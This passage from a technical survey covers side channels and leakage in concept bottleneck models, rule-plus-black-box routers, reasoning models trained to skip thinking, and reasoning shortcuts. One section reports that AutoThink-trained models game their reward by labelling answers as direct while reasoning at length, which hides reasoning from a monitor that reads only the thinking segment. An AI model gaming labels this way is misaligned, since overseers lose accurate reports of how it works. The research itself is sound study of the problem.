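| Knee X-rays, complete concepts | bottleneck | 69 | 96 | 39 | – |
| Knee X-rays, complete concepts | with channel | 72 | 78 | 67 | 46 |
| CIFAR-100, incomplete concepts | bottleneck | 11 | 20 | 1 | – |
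| CIFAR-100, incomplete concepts | with channel | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |

The bird model was getting nearly all of its answers from the opaque channel. It still scored 75% with another bird's concepts, but only 4% with a random channel. Correcting the concepts raised its accuracy from 79% to 93%, which on its own would look like good evidence that the model uses them.

The bird result is more striking because, while learning to name the species, the predictor received the true concepts rather than the model's estimates of them. Those concepts were enough to identify almost every bird, as the bottleneck's 99% accuracy shows. The channel could add almost nothing on the training pictures, yet the predictor came to depend on it.

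CIFAR-100 is a fairer test of whether a channel carries only what the concepts leave out. Its 100 classes fall into 20 groups of five, and the only concept is the group, so a model needs the channel to choose among the five. If the channel carried only that choice, a wrong group would almost always lead to a wrong class. But random concepts lowered accuracy only from 60% to 59%, so the channel must have been carrying the group as well.

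Scrambling can produce combinations that never occur, such as a crow's concepts beside a gull's channel values. The predictor's behaviour on these may be a poor guide to how much it relies on each in real pictures. Still, the difference between a fall from 79% to 4% in one direction and to 75% in the other is too large for this to explain.

### Information in the concepts, and use of the channel

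Havasi and colleagues also propose a completeness score, I(y; c) / I(y; c, x), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The score divides the information that the concepts (c) provide about the answer (y) by the information that the concepts and the picture (x) provide together. If every picture in CIFAR-100 identifies its class and the classes are equally common, the concepts and the picture together provide log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. The group alone provides log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. The completeness score is then 65%, although a model that knows only the group can name the right class only 20% of the time.

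The score is useful for deciding whether a list of concepts needs more entries. Havasi and colleagues also recommend it for understanding how much a model relies on its side channel, but Debot and Marra disagree with that use. To estimate the score, Havasi and colleagues train a small network to guess z from the concepts, then check how well the model predicts with the guessed values. In the exclusive-or example, the network could guess z₁ and z₂ perfectly because the concepts determine both. The completeness score would be 100% even though the weights on the concepts are zero.

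The same objection weakens another finding by Havasi and colleagues. They found that their side-channel models, when given guessed channel values, performed as well as models with no channel, and concluded that the channel held exactly the information missing from the concepts. But a channel that also duplicated the concepts would pass this test, because the small network could reconstruct the duplicated part. Debot and Marra's objection seems right for anyone who wants to know what produced an answer, but the completeness score is more useful to someone who is only deciding whether to pay for more concept labels.

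### A channel that moves with corrections

Duplicated information causes trouble when a user corrects a concept but the channel still contains the old value. The model by Marcou and colleagues is designed to update both. It describes each picture's concept and channel scores with a single multivariate Gaussian, a bell-curve distribution over many quantities that includes how they vary together. Correcting a concept then shifts the expected values of any channel scores that vary with it.

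If a concept score and a channel value each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, a user who corrects the model's concept score from 0 to 2 raises the expected channel value by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. With many concepts, the same principle applies, but the calculation uses matrices.

On the bird task with 22 concepts, the model reached 68.2% accuracy before any corrections, compared with 49.0% for a similar model without a channel and 64.8% for an ordinary network with no concepts. On a task with 50 kinds of animal and only 9 concepts, the channel raised accuracy from about 68% to 92%. These large gains show why designers keep adding channels. When Marcou and colleagues supplied all 22 correct bird concepts, accuracy rose above 90%. A linear classifier given the same true concepts scored 84.9%, so the channel was still contributing information the concepts lacked, as its designers intended.

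Without the extra loss term that rewards correct answers after concept corrections, the effect of corrections depended heavily on the channel's width. A model with 20 channel values still responded to corrections, but correcting the concepts in a model with 500 values left its accuracy almost unchanged, although it predicted the concepts about equally well. The linked distribution was evidently not enough to keep the concepts influential. With the extra term, both models responded strongly.

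Marcou and colleagues identify a gap in the mechanism that may account for this. A network may give crows both a high score for "black wings" and a high value in some channel, so the two are correlated across the dataset. The correction works only through the link the model records for an individual picture, which can be close to zero even when the correlation across pictures is strong. The user's correction would then leave the channel's version of "black wings" unchanged. Their experiments measure only how accuracy responds to corrections. None replaces the channel's values to see how many answers stay the same, so the model's opaque share remains unknown.

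### Reliance across scale and over time

The best evidence of a shift towards named concepts comes from language models. Madsen and colleagues built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and placed a concept layer just before the final step that picks each word. A candidate word's score is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a residual, the part that no concept accounts for. Across training runs that spanned a thousandfold range of computing power, more of the prediction came from concepts and less from the residual in the larger runs.

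That is the opposite of what we would expect from a general drift towards the opaque path. However, these models' training combined accuracy with objectives meant to keep the concepts in use and aligned with their labels. The models also contain representations without human labels, which Madsen and colleagues call "unknown", so a smaller residual doesn't by itself mean that named concepts took over its role. The extra computing power went into larger models as well as more training, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of training for longer.

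None of these studies tracks how reliance changes over training epochs, or passes through the training data. Debot and Marra trained for 80 epochs, then measured the version with the lowest loss on held-out data. Havasi and colleagues varied the number of concepts, and Marcou and colleagues varied the width of the channel. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* comes closest, conjecturing that models with few concepts may need extra epochs to fully exploit the channel because dropout slows its learning. If so, reliance would rise late in training, at least in models with dropout. Testing this would require only saving the model at intervals and calculating SIS for each saved version on the same pictures.

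## Routers that choose between a legible path and a fallback

Unlike a side channel's, a router's opaque share can be measured by counting the inputs it sends to the fallback. Some routers follow fixed rules, while others change during training. The best-documented of the latter are language models that learn when to write out their reasoning and when to answer directly.

### Rules first, a black box for the rest

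Wang and Lin, in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, use the readable model itself as the router. Their hybrid rule set first checks an input against its "yes" rules and answers yes if any of them match. Otherwise it checks the "no" rules and answers no if any of those match. Inputs that match none of the rules go to a pre-trained black box, so the reason an input was sent there is always readable.

The training procedure searches for the rules that minimise

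error rate + λ × (number of rules) + β × (share of inputs left to the black box)

Wang and Lin use this form in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, but they count the conditions inside the rules instead of the rules. Without the middle term, the search would find long rules that fit a handful of training cases perfectly and fail on new ones. The last term penalizes opacity. If β is 0.01, extending the rules to another 10% of inputs lowers the total by 0.001, which is worth doing if it adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the error rate and needs no extra rules.

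The formula penalizes each rule but not the complexity of the black box. If β is too small to offset the penalty for a rule, the best solution is often to have no rules and leave every decision opaque.

In practice, β controlled coverage poorly. Ferry and colleagues trained hybrid rule sets with 20 values of β spread over four orders of magnitude, repeating each with different random seeds. On the Adult Income dataset, where the task is to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, the share of people covered by rules jumped from 0 to 0.5 at around β = 0.01. Runs with identical settings also ended with different coverage, because the search makes random changes to the rules.

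A better search would not necessarily remove the jump. Suppose three hypothetical rule sets cover 0%, 25% and 50% of people, with error rates of 15.0%, 15.4% and 15.5%. If β is the weight on the share of people left uncovered, and we ignore any penalty on the rules themselves, their totals are 0.150 + β, 0.154 + 0.75β and 0.155 + 0.5β. The middle one beats the first only if β is above 0.016, and beats the third only if β is below 0.004. No value of β selects it, so coverage jumps from 0 to 50% at β = 0.01. Any weighted sum can skip intermediate compromises in this way.

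A later method, the companion rule list, does not require choosing a single β. It learns one ordered list of rules, and the user sets the coverage by deciding how far down the list to place the black box. But coverage can change by a large amount from one position to the next, and the size of these steps varies from run to run. On COMPAS, a set of records used to predict whether a person convicted of a crime will reoffend within two years, in half of the runs a user who wanted at least 50% coverage would have had to accept about 75%.

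Ferry and colleagues make coverage a hard constraint instead. The user sets a minimum, such as 70%, and the algorithm searches for the best rule list that meets it. It discards a family of lists once it can prove that none of them will beat the best one found so far, so a search that runs to completion is guaranteed to find the best list. One version fits rules around an already trained black box, so the rules can correct the black box's mistakes. The other learns the rules first, then trains the black box with extra weight on the cases the rules don't cover.

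These hybrids, which put a list of rules in front of a black box, could decide about 70% of cases by rules and still match the accuracy of the black box alone on Adult Income and a larger dataset about employment in Texas. This held for all three kinds of black box tested. On the employment data, one hybrid with six rules was 74.0% accurate, and its rules covered 70.1% of people. A hybrid rule set of the older kind was 72.8% accurate and covered 64.3%. On COMPAS, a hybrid with three rules was 68.1% accurate, which was better than the black box alone, and its rules covered 42.7% of cases.

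On Adult Income, the older objective could leave every decision to the black box, even though an equally accurate system needed it for only about 30% of them. The extra opacity came from how the objective weighted black-box use and how it was optimized.

In the rules-first version, coverage on the training data nearly always ended up just above the required minimum. This is weak evidence that training uses as much of the opaque path as the constraint allows, because this version chooses its rules assuming that the black box will get every remaining case right, except where identical inputs have different labels. Under that assumption, an extra rule can never reduce the error.

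The rules stay fixed after training, so the hypothesis hardly applies to these systems. They are more useful as evidence that a designer can cap the opaque share, often without giving up much.

### Fallbacks for failed translations

Fixed routers also appeared in early systems built around language models. Logic-LM, a 2023 system, used a language model to translate questions into logic for a solver. If the solver rejected the translation, the language model could try to repair it using the error message. If that failed too, the system fell back on a guess or on the language model's own chain of thought. The router is just the solver's grammar. A written chain of thought is less opaque than a bare answer, but it lacks the solver's guarantee that each step follows from the last.

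ViperGPT, from the same year, answered questions about images by writing a short program. The program could call specialised tools, such as one that finds objects, but it could also query a general image-and-language model. This makes the router harder to classify, because a readable program doesn't always show how the system got its answer. A program that finds the muffins, counts them and divides by the number of children shows each of those steps, but a single line that forwards the original question to the general model doesn't show how that model reached its answer.

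Neither system trained its language model to use the opaque fallback, so the share of questions sent there could not drift. A fixed routing rule would offer less protection if someone trained the translator on outcomes. Suppose that, for a certain kind of question, the solver route is right 70% of the time and the fallback is right 80% of the time. The translator would then earn more reward by writing logic that the solver rejects, so training would move those questions to the fallback even though the rule stayed the same.

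### Learning when to think

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long "thinking" segment, full of false starts and checks, and then a tidy solution. To save time and computing power, several groups in 2025 trained models to skip the thinking segment when they don't need it. The model itself becomes the router, and the first few characters of its output determine which path it takes. These experiments are probably the most direct test of the hypothesis, because the reward is simple and the share of answers that skip the thinking segment is easy to count.

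In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 40,000 mathematics problems. A response earned 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not, plus a bonus δ if it skipped the thinking segment. They then subtracted the original model's average accuracy on that problem. Training therefore favours a direct answer only if the direct success rate plus δ is higher than both the success rate with thinking and the original model's success rate. With a bonus of 0.05, a model that succeeds 90% of the time with thinking should answer directly if it succeeds 88% of the time without thinking, but not if it succeeds only 60% of the time.

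An outcome reward can only reinforce paths that the model tries, and at the start of training the models almost never skipped the thinking segment to answer directly. The researchers therefore forced half of the training responses to begin with the marker that ends the thinking segment. A model trained in the standard way, without this forcing, kept thinking about every problem, and its responses became shorter at first and then longer again.

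Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Thinkless*. They first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write both long and short responses. The table gives the percentage of problems that each trained model answered without a thinking segment. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, MATH-500 contains high-school competition problems, and AIME 2024 is a much harder competition.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
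|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptThink 1.5B, no bonus | 70.4 | 50.0 | 0.2 |
| AdaptThink 1.5B, bonus 0.05 | 86.9 | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| AdaptThink 1.5B, bonus 0.1 | 91.7 | 90.4 | 83.5 |
| AdaptThink 7B, bonus 0.05 | 99.6 | 76.6 | 6.3 |
| Thinkless 1.5B | 86.7 | 48.4 | 0.0 |

The first row, where there was no bonus, matters most. The model was rewarded only for accuracy, but it still switched to direct answers on most of the easy problems and half of the medium ones, though on almost none of the hard ones. This matches the earlier prediction for a router that looks at its input.

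Zhang and colleagues suggest that direct answers may have an inherent advantage on simple problems. If so, the small model acquired most of that advantage during training. Before training, it solved 69.8% of the GSM8K problems directly and 79.0% with thinking. Afterwards, it solved 84.6% overall while using thinking on fewer than a third of them. The length limit may also contribute to the advantage, since a response that ran past about 16,000 tokens (word fragments) was cut off and received no reward. The percentages are also noisy. On GSM8K, the share of direct answers fell from 70.4% to 55.6% when the bonus was raised from 0 to 0.01, although raising the bonus should not reduce that share.

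A large bonus for skipping thinking pushes the model to skip it even where thinking helps. With the bonus, δ, set to 0.1, the small model answered 83.5% of the AIME problems without thinking. Its accuracy on AIME was 26.7%, compared with 29.4% before training and 34.8% after training with no bonus. The designers chose that trade-off openly by setting δ, but a team that watched only average accuracy would hardly notice it, because the average across the three benchmarks was half a point lower than before training.

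### The share over the course of training

Thinkless gives a correct short answer a reward of 1, a correct long answer a reward of 1 − γ, and any wrong answer a reward of −1. If the short and long success rates on a problem are s and t, the expected rewards are 2s − 1 and (2 − γ)t − 1. The short answer has the higher expected reward when s is greater than (1 − γ/2)t. With γ = 0.2, a model that solves a problem 80% of the time with thinking earns more on average by skipping the thinking if it succeeds more than 72% of the time without it.

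Fang and colleagues first trained the model with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it almost completely stopped using extended reasoning. Within 120 updates, fewer than 10 of the 1,024 responses per update were long, and the model chose short answers for both easy and hard problems.

The cause was an unintended effect of how the algorithm scaled the learning signal. The model chooses its path with a single token at the start of the response, and the algorithm divided each token's learning signal by the length of the whole response. The signal for that first token was therefore a tenth as strong in a 5,000-token response as in a 500-token one, so training reinforced successful short responses much faster than successful long ones. As a result, training moved nearly all the work off the thinking path, even though that path was more accurate on hard problems.

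The researchers then gave the first token its own fixed weight, regardless of response length. The share of short answers now fell at first, because long responses were more accurate, and rose later as the model got better at short answers. Anyone who measured this model only early in training would have concluded that work was moving towards written reasoning.

The weight on the first token also affects which path the model uses. If the weight is too high, the model settles on a path before its short answers have had time to improve, so it uses thinking for many problems it could later have solved directly. In the earlier router model, settling too soon trapped work on the opaque path. Here it keeps work on the thinking path instead, because that path performs better at the start.

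*Learning When to Think* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a third system, AutoThink. According to *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), AutoThink's basic reward gives a response with thinking 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and a direct answer 2 if correct and −1 if wrong. If thinking succeeds at rate t and answering directly succeeds at rate s, the expected rewards are t and 3s − 1. When the two paths are equally reliable, the direct one earns more if they succeed over half the time and less if they succeed under half the time, so the reward favors thinking on hard problems.

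AutoThink trains in three stages with different rewards, and Gan and colleagues tested the model after each stage. On AIME 2024, the share of direct answers fell from 22.8% to 19.0% and then to 13.3%. On a set of Olympiad problems, it rose from 37.3% to 59.6% and then fell to 46.8%. Because the rewards changed between stages, these figures don't isolate the effect of more training. But neither they nor the Thinkless curve shows the steady growth that the hypothesis predicts.

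### Reasoning that moves into the answer

These percentages depend on what a "direct answer" contains. The systems classify a response by how it begins, so a model can open with the direct-answer marker, reason at length anyway, and still receive the higher reward if its answer is correct.

Gan and colleagues found that AutoThink was reasoning in answers that were supposed to be direct. After its first stage of training, these answers averaged 10,845 tokens on AIME 2024 problems, compared with 11,976 for responses with a thinking segment. One included words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and repeated the marker that ends the thinking segment. Tu, Lin and colleagues, who developed AutoThink, had acknowledged in *Learning When to Think* that it might do this.

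To see how the behaviour develops, Gan and colleagues trained a model with AutoThink's basic reward, which stayed fixed throughout, and searched its direct answers for such words. On average across three sets of mathematics problems, 3.9% of the direct answers contained them after 100 training steps, 17.9% after 300 and 94.2% after 500. This is the clearest drift over training in any of the router studies.

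Their remedy is to limit the length of direct answers separately for each problem. When the model uses a thinking segment, it writes a tidy solution afterwards, and the length of that solution indicates how much text the problem needs. The limit is twice the average length of these solutions. If they average 400 tokens, a direct answer of up to 800 tokens earns the normal reward, while a longer one earns −2 even if it is correct. With this rule, 5.1% of direct answers contained reflective words after 500 steps.

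The rule also made direct answers much rarer. The finished model gave them for 1.7% of AIME 2024 problems and 20.7% of the Olympiad problems, compared with 13.3% and 46.8% for the finished version of AutoThink. Many of AutoThink's direct answers may therefore have contained ordinary reasoning. The harsh penalty could also explain part of the difference, because it makes direct answers risky if the model can't predict their length.

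AdaptThink has less of this problem. In their own check, Zhang and colleagues found reflective words in 7.9% of the smaller model's direct answers, slightly below the 8.2% for the original model when forced to skip thinking. For the larger model, the share rose from 0.9% in the original to 4.2% with AdaptThink. But when Gan and colleagues tested the small model on harder benchmarks, its direct answers averaged 2,281 tokens, nearly three times as long as those from their own method.

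This kind of cheating does fairly little harm to legibility, because the model still writes out its reasoning in a different part of the response, where a user can read it. A monitor that reads only the thinking segment would miss it, and a developer who relies on the label would overestimate how much of the reasoning is opaque. Both can avoid these errors by reading the whole response.

Even genuine direct answers usually contain some reasoning. The larger AdaptThink model skipped the thinking segment on 99.6% of GSM8K problems, but its responses still averaged 309 tokens, enough for a worked solution to a grade-school problem. These responses leave out the exploration, meaning the rejected approaches, doubts and checks. A reader can still verify the mathematics but learns less about how the model arrived at it. The share of direct answers therefore doesn't measure the share of opaque ones,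 and for these models it is probably a large overestimate.

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) offer a better way to count in *Thinking Inertia*. They split each response into the final answer and the accompanying text. They then measure the percentage of responses that contain only the answer, and the percentage in which the text before the answer includes at least one explicit step of inference. A second language model, given only the question and that text, classifies whether such a step is present. Its classifications matched human labels 98.8% of the time.

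By this measure, models often still reason with their thinking mode turned off. With thinking disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote explicit inferences in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Models wrote inferences least often on yes-or-no questions and somewhat more often on multiple-choice ones.

In five models whose thinking mode could be fully disabled, strict instructions to give only the answer raised the average share of answer-only responses on open-ended tasks from near zero to about 40%. Average accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the responses that complied, their accuracy fell by almost 38 points. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so models could most easily skip written steps on these tasks.

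### When accuracy brings the writing back

In all three of the 2025 experiments, the designers wanted models to think less. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept thinking mode off throughout and based the reward only on whether the answer was correct. They trained three Qwen3 models, which can work with or without a thinking segment, and switched thinking off by including an empty, already closed thinking segment in the prompt.

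The models began to reason visibly again. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 17% to 43% on 90 AIME problems. Its average number of reflective words and phrases per response rose from 1.3 to 13.0, and its responses grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. The two smaller models changed in the same direction. All three still fell well short of their original thinking mode, in which responses ran to 16,000 tokens or more and contained over 120 such expressions.

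Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the improvement came from the model's existing thinking mode or from something new. They had the original model process the same text with thinking on and off, and identified the eight directions in each layer's activations that best separated the two modes. As the trained model wrote its answers, they replaced its activations along those directions with the original model's. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%, erasing 75% of the gain over the original model's 18.9%. Reflective expressions fell from 13.0 to 3.9 per response. Replacing eight directions chosen for their general variability removed only 22% of the gain, and replacing eight random directions removed none.

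The reverse swap gave the original model half of the improvement without any training, so most of the gain seems to come from reviving a way of working that the model already had. But the experiment can't separate the effects of the internal state from those of the text, because the replacement changed both. The model might need the extra writing to solve the problems, or the same internal change might cause better answers and more writing, each separately.

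A reward for correctness could plausibly have this effect because GRPO, which compares several responses to the same problem, gives more weight to rare successes. In a group of five, a single correct response gets a weight of 1.79, while each correct response in a group with four gets 0.45. The rare successes tend to be on harder problems and to look more like the model's thinking mode. Even among responses to the same problem, the correct ones resembled that mode slightly more than the wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues found that a single training step using these weights moved the model's activations towards the thinking mode, while a step with the weights shuffled within each group moved them slightly away from it.

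This result goes against the hypothesis. The designers had closed the thinking segment, which left the model free to answer with no visible reasoning, but training for accuracy made it write more. The result is consistent with the no-bonus version of AdaptThink, which kept using thinking on nearly every AIME problem. Writing out the reasoning helps the model on problems this hard, and Zhu and colleagues' reward did not penalize length.

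## Readable steps that carry something else

Side channels and routers have a second path that a researcher can cut off or count. A system without a second path can still be hard to read if its steps do something other than what their names describe.

### Modules that don't do their named job

A neural module network answers a question by assembling small neural networks into a program. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a picture, it finds the dogs, picks out the black ones, counts both groups and compares the counts. Anyone can read the program, but the modules usually learn only from whether the final answer was right, so training doesn't require the "find" module to locate the dogs.

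*Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021) gives an example of how one module can take over another's function. Suppose the question is about red objects to the left of a cube. The module for "left of" also receives information from the words of the question, so it may learn to select only objects that are both red and on the left. The answer is still correct, but the later "red" step no longer filters anything out.

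Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. In one task, the model judged whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs. For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around the objects that each module should have selected. The researchers gave the model the correct program, so any mismatch came from the modules. They scored the match with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed objects and wrong ones. The best possible score was 0.89, because the software that proposes candidate boxes misses some objects.

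| Model | Accuracy (%) | Module F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no modules | 71.7 | – |
| Expressive "count" | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| "Count" that only adds up probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| "Count" that also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| The same, with other words hidden | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| The same, with "find" and "filter" pretrained | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| The same, with both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 |

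The expressive "count" module receives the picture's visual features, so it can produce the right number even when the output of "find" is wrong. In one example it correctly answered three, although "find" had given most of the boxes meaningless probabilities. A "count" module that can only add up the probabilities it receives gets the right number only if "find" selects roughly the right objects, so errors in the count train "find" to select them.

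Hiding the other words addresses the problem in Berlot-Attwell's example. The language encoder blends each word with its neighbours, so the representation of "llamas" in a sentence about llamas eating also contains "eating". Before the change, "find llamas" selected none of the llamas in one picture, presumably because none of them was eating. The other change, pretraining, trains "find" and "filter" directly on another dataset with labelled objects. Together, the two changes gave the best module score, 0.47, which is still only about half of what was possible. Accuracy was 2.5 points lower than with the expressive version.

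On the other task, answering questions about written passages, added supervision improved the modules' scores and made the answers slightly more accurate. Subramanian and colleagues scored each module by the negative logarithm of the probability it placed on the correct words, so lower is better. A module that places half the probability on a single correct phrase scores 0.7, and one that places 1% on it scores 4.6. Directly training the modules that find numbers and dates lowered the average score from 11.2 to 6.5. The general "find" module also improved, although it received no direct training.

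More faithful modules did not always generalise better. On the photographs, the least faithful model tended to perform best on new kinds of program. On the passages, however, module supervision raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3 for models trained on questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums.

A designer can also replace learned modules with fixed code. Berlot-Attwell describes the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which does this for most of its operations. Those steps do exactly what their names describe, but someone has to write each new operation because the system can't learn it.

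### What a score of 0.73 can carry

Leakage is possible because a concept score, such as 0.73 for "black wings", reflects how far the picture is from the model's boundary between yes and no. Many features of the picture besides the wings can affect that distance.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this with concepts that should have been useless. They trained a network to say whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using pictures that included no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer was always no. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two scores. The second network reached 69% accuracy, though it should have done no better than chance (50%).

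The first network learned to produce those scores without being trained to tell odd numbers from even ones, so leakage doesn't require the joint training that Koh and colleagues used in one version of their bird classifier. The scores for "is a 4" happened to follow the main direction in which the pictures varied, and that direction alone could predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Rounding each score to yes or no removes much of this information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data whose concepts were uninformative by design, and accuracy fell back to about 50%. But a long list of rounded concepts can still carry a lot of information about a picture. Mahinpei and colleagues generated meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of possible images. With 100 of these, a model could tell odd digits from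 even ones 78% of the time from yes-or-no values and 92% of the time from scores. Good accuracy from a long concept list is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are relevant, even when the values are yes-or-no, contain nothing beyond their definitions, and so don't leak in the strict sense.

### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete. On the bird photographs with 22 concepts, a bottleneck with very little leakage was right 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 extra unlabelled values was right 73.3% of the time and identified the concepts about equally well.

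On this account, leakage is "benign" if the leaked part, R, supplies everything about the answer that the concepts lack, and if the information about each concept is stored where a user's correction overwrites it. The first condition can be written I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), where Y is the answer, C the concepts and X the picture. Even if both conditions hold, the final stage might not use the concepts, so training has to encourage it to. Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that penalizes the model's error when it receives all the true concepts. Marcou and colleagues used a similar term, and both made leaky models respond well to corrections that had barely affected them before.

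The extra term also changed which inputs mattered most. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the leaky model's final stage with the five largest in the low-leakage bottleneck. On average, 4.3 of the five matched with the term and 2.0 without it. Two low-leakage bottlenecks trained from different random starting points shared about 4.5.

This is good evidence that a leaky model can use named concepts sensibly, but weak evidence about how much its answers depend on the leaked information. Five large weights can coexist with 500 small ones that together decide many answers, and the 26-point gain in accuracy suggests that the small ones do. The 500 values are also a side channel in the sense used here, so the example doesn't show that hidden information inside a labelled score is harmless. Espinosa Zarlenga would reply to the first point that a model without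 leakage explains no more and gets more answers wrong. That seems right for a user who mainly wants accurate answers and the ability to correct them, but it is less satisfying for one who wants to know why the model gave an answer. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts as a legitimate concern that leaked information can help a model exploit misleading correlations, and doesn't try to rebut it.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

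In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network identifies concepts and logical rules derive the answer from them. The rules are readable and the system always follows them, but the concepts may not mean what their names suggest. Researchers call it a reasoning shortcut when a system satisfies its rules and gets the right answers with the wrong concepts.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car whose rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the car's network reports pedestrians as red lights, the car will still stop every time it should. But if someone reuses that network in an ambulance whose rule permits crossing red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians.

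The simplest case is again exclusive-or, y = c₁ XOR c₂. Suppose the network gets both concepts backwards:

| True c₁, c₂ | Correct y | Concepts reported | y from the reported concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

This network gets every answer right despite getting every concept wrong. The loss depends only on y, so it's the same for this network as for one that reads the concepts correctly. The network also has no side channel to cut off, so a test that counted answers depending on one would give an opaque share of zero.

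The number of shortcuts depends on how the network reads its input. If it reads both concepts together, it can report each of the four combinations as either of the two that give the same y. That makes 2⁴ = 16 ways to get y right every time, 15 of which misreport at least one combination. If it reads each concept separately with the same function, there are only four possible functions: keep the value, flip it, always report 0 or always report 1. The last two make y always 0, so flipping is the only shortcut.

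van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, ran this case with pictures of handwritten 0s and 1s, reading each picture separately. All 20 of their training runs learned to give the right answers, and 11 of the 20 learned the digits backwards. That is about what we'd expect from a coin toss. More training wouldn't help, because, as *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out, a shortcut already achieves the best possible loss and ordinary gradient training provides no way out. So a shortcut of this kind is not a gradual drift. The model can settle on it as soon as it fits the data.

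Ideally, when a model can't determine which reading is right, its probabilities would reflect that uncertainty. A network that predicts each digit independently can't do this and still solve the task, because giving each digit a 50% chance of being 1 also gives y a 50% chance of being 1. A network that predicts the digits together can split its probability between (0, 1) and (1, 0), which both give y = 1, and van Krieken and colleagues trained one to do so. However, predicting the digits together also allows more shortcuts.

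Some tasks have no shortcuts. When the label is the exclusive-or of three concepts, flipping all three changes the label, so *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) finds that reading each concept separately leaves only the correct solution. Adding two digits also has no shortcuts if the network reads each digit separately and the training data covers all the pairs. For example, only 0 + 0 gives 0, which fixes the meaning of 0. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as being able to swap 1 and 2 when the only rule is that two digits add up to 3.

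### When the model also learns the rule

In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) extend this analysis to models that learn the final rule as well as the concepts, which allows many more shortcuts. For the task of deciding whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd, they count 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model learns it.

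They also prove when a model is safe from shortcuts. The proof requires that the input determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that the final stage never becomes more confident by spreading probability over concepts that imply different answers. Under these conditions, if the task has no shortcuts that map each set of true concepts to a single set of reported ones, any model that fits the data perfectly has learned the intended concepts and rule, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or renaming. The proof is useful mainly for checking a task before training, since finding such shortcuts shows only that a model could learn one.

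In their experiments, models often did. The table gives F1 scores for answers and for concepts. Unlike Koh and colleagues' bird classifier, these models received no concept labels in training.

| Task | Final rule | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | given | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Sum of two digits | learned | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Is the sum odd? | given | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Is the sum odd? | learned | 0.90 | 0.09 |
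| Classifying scenes of simple objects | given | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Classifying scenes of simple objects | learned | 0.99 | 0.19 |

The first task has no shortcuts, and the models learned the right concepts on it without seeing any concept labels. So training on answers alone can produce accurate labels if the task can only be solved with the right concepts.

Bortolotti and colleagues also trained a model on the odd-sum task without any pairs in which an even digit came before an odd one. It scored 0.99 on familiar kinds of pair and 0.01 on the missing kind. Full concept labels raised the score on the missing kind to 0.40, and also training the final rule on true concepts raised it to 0.97. Remedies that need no labels, such as requiring the model to reconstruct the picture from its concepts, did not improve the concepts.

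### Does closing the hatch move work into labelled steps?

Labelled variables might carry information that their labels don't describe. If the labels don't cover everything the answer depends on, the loss rewards any variable that can carry the rest. Once a designer removes the unlabelled values, only the labelled variables are left to carry it.

A small experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. Their artificial data had three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the answer was yes if at least two were true. Someone who knows only the first two concepts can determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time, and must guess otherwise, for an accuracy of 75%. A model with only two values in its bottleneck, both labelled, was right more than 90% of the time, so those values must also have carried information about the third concept.

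The researchers used AUC to measure how well each labelled value revealed the third concept. AUC is the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, and an AUC of 0.5 means no information.

| Bottleneck | AUC for the third concept, from the first value | From the second value |
|---|---|---|
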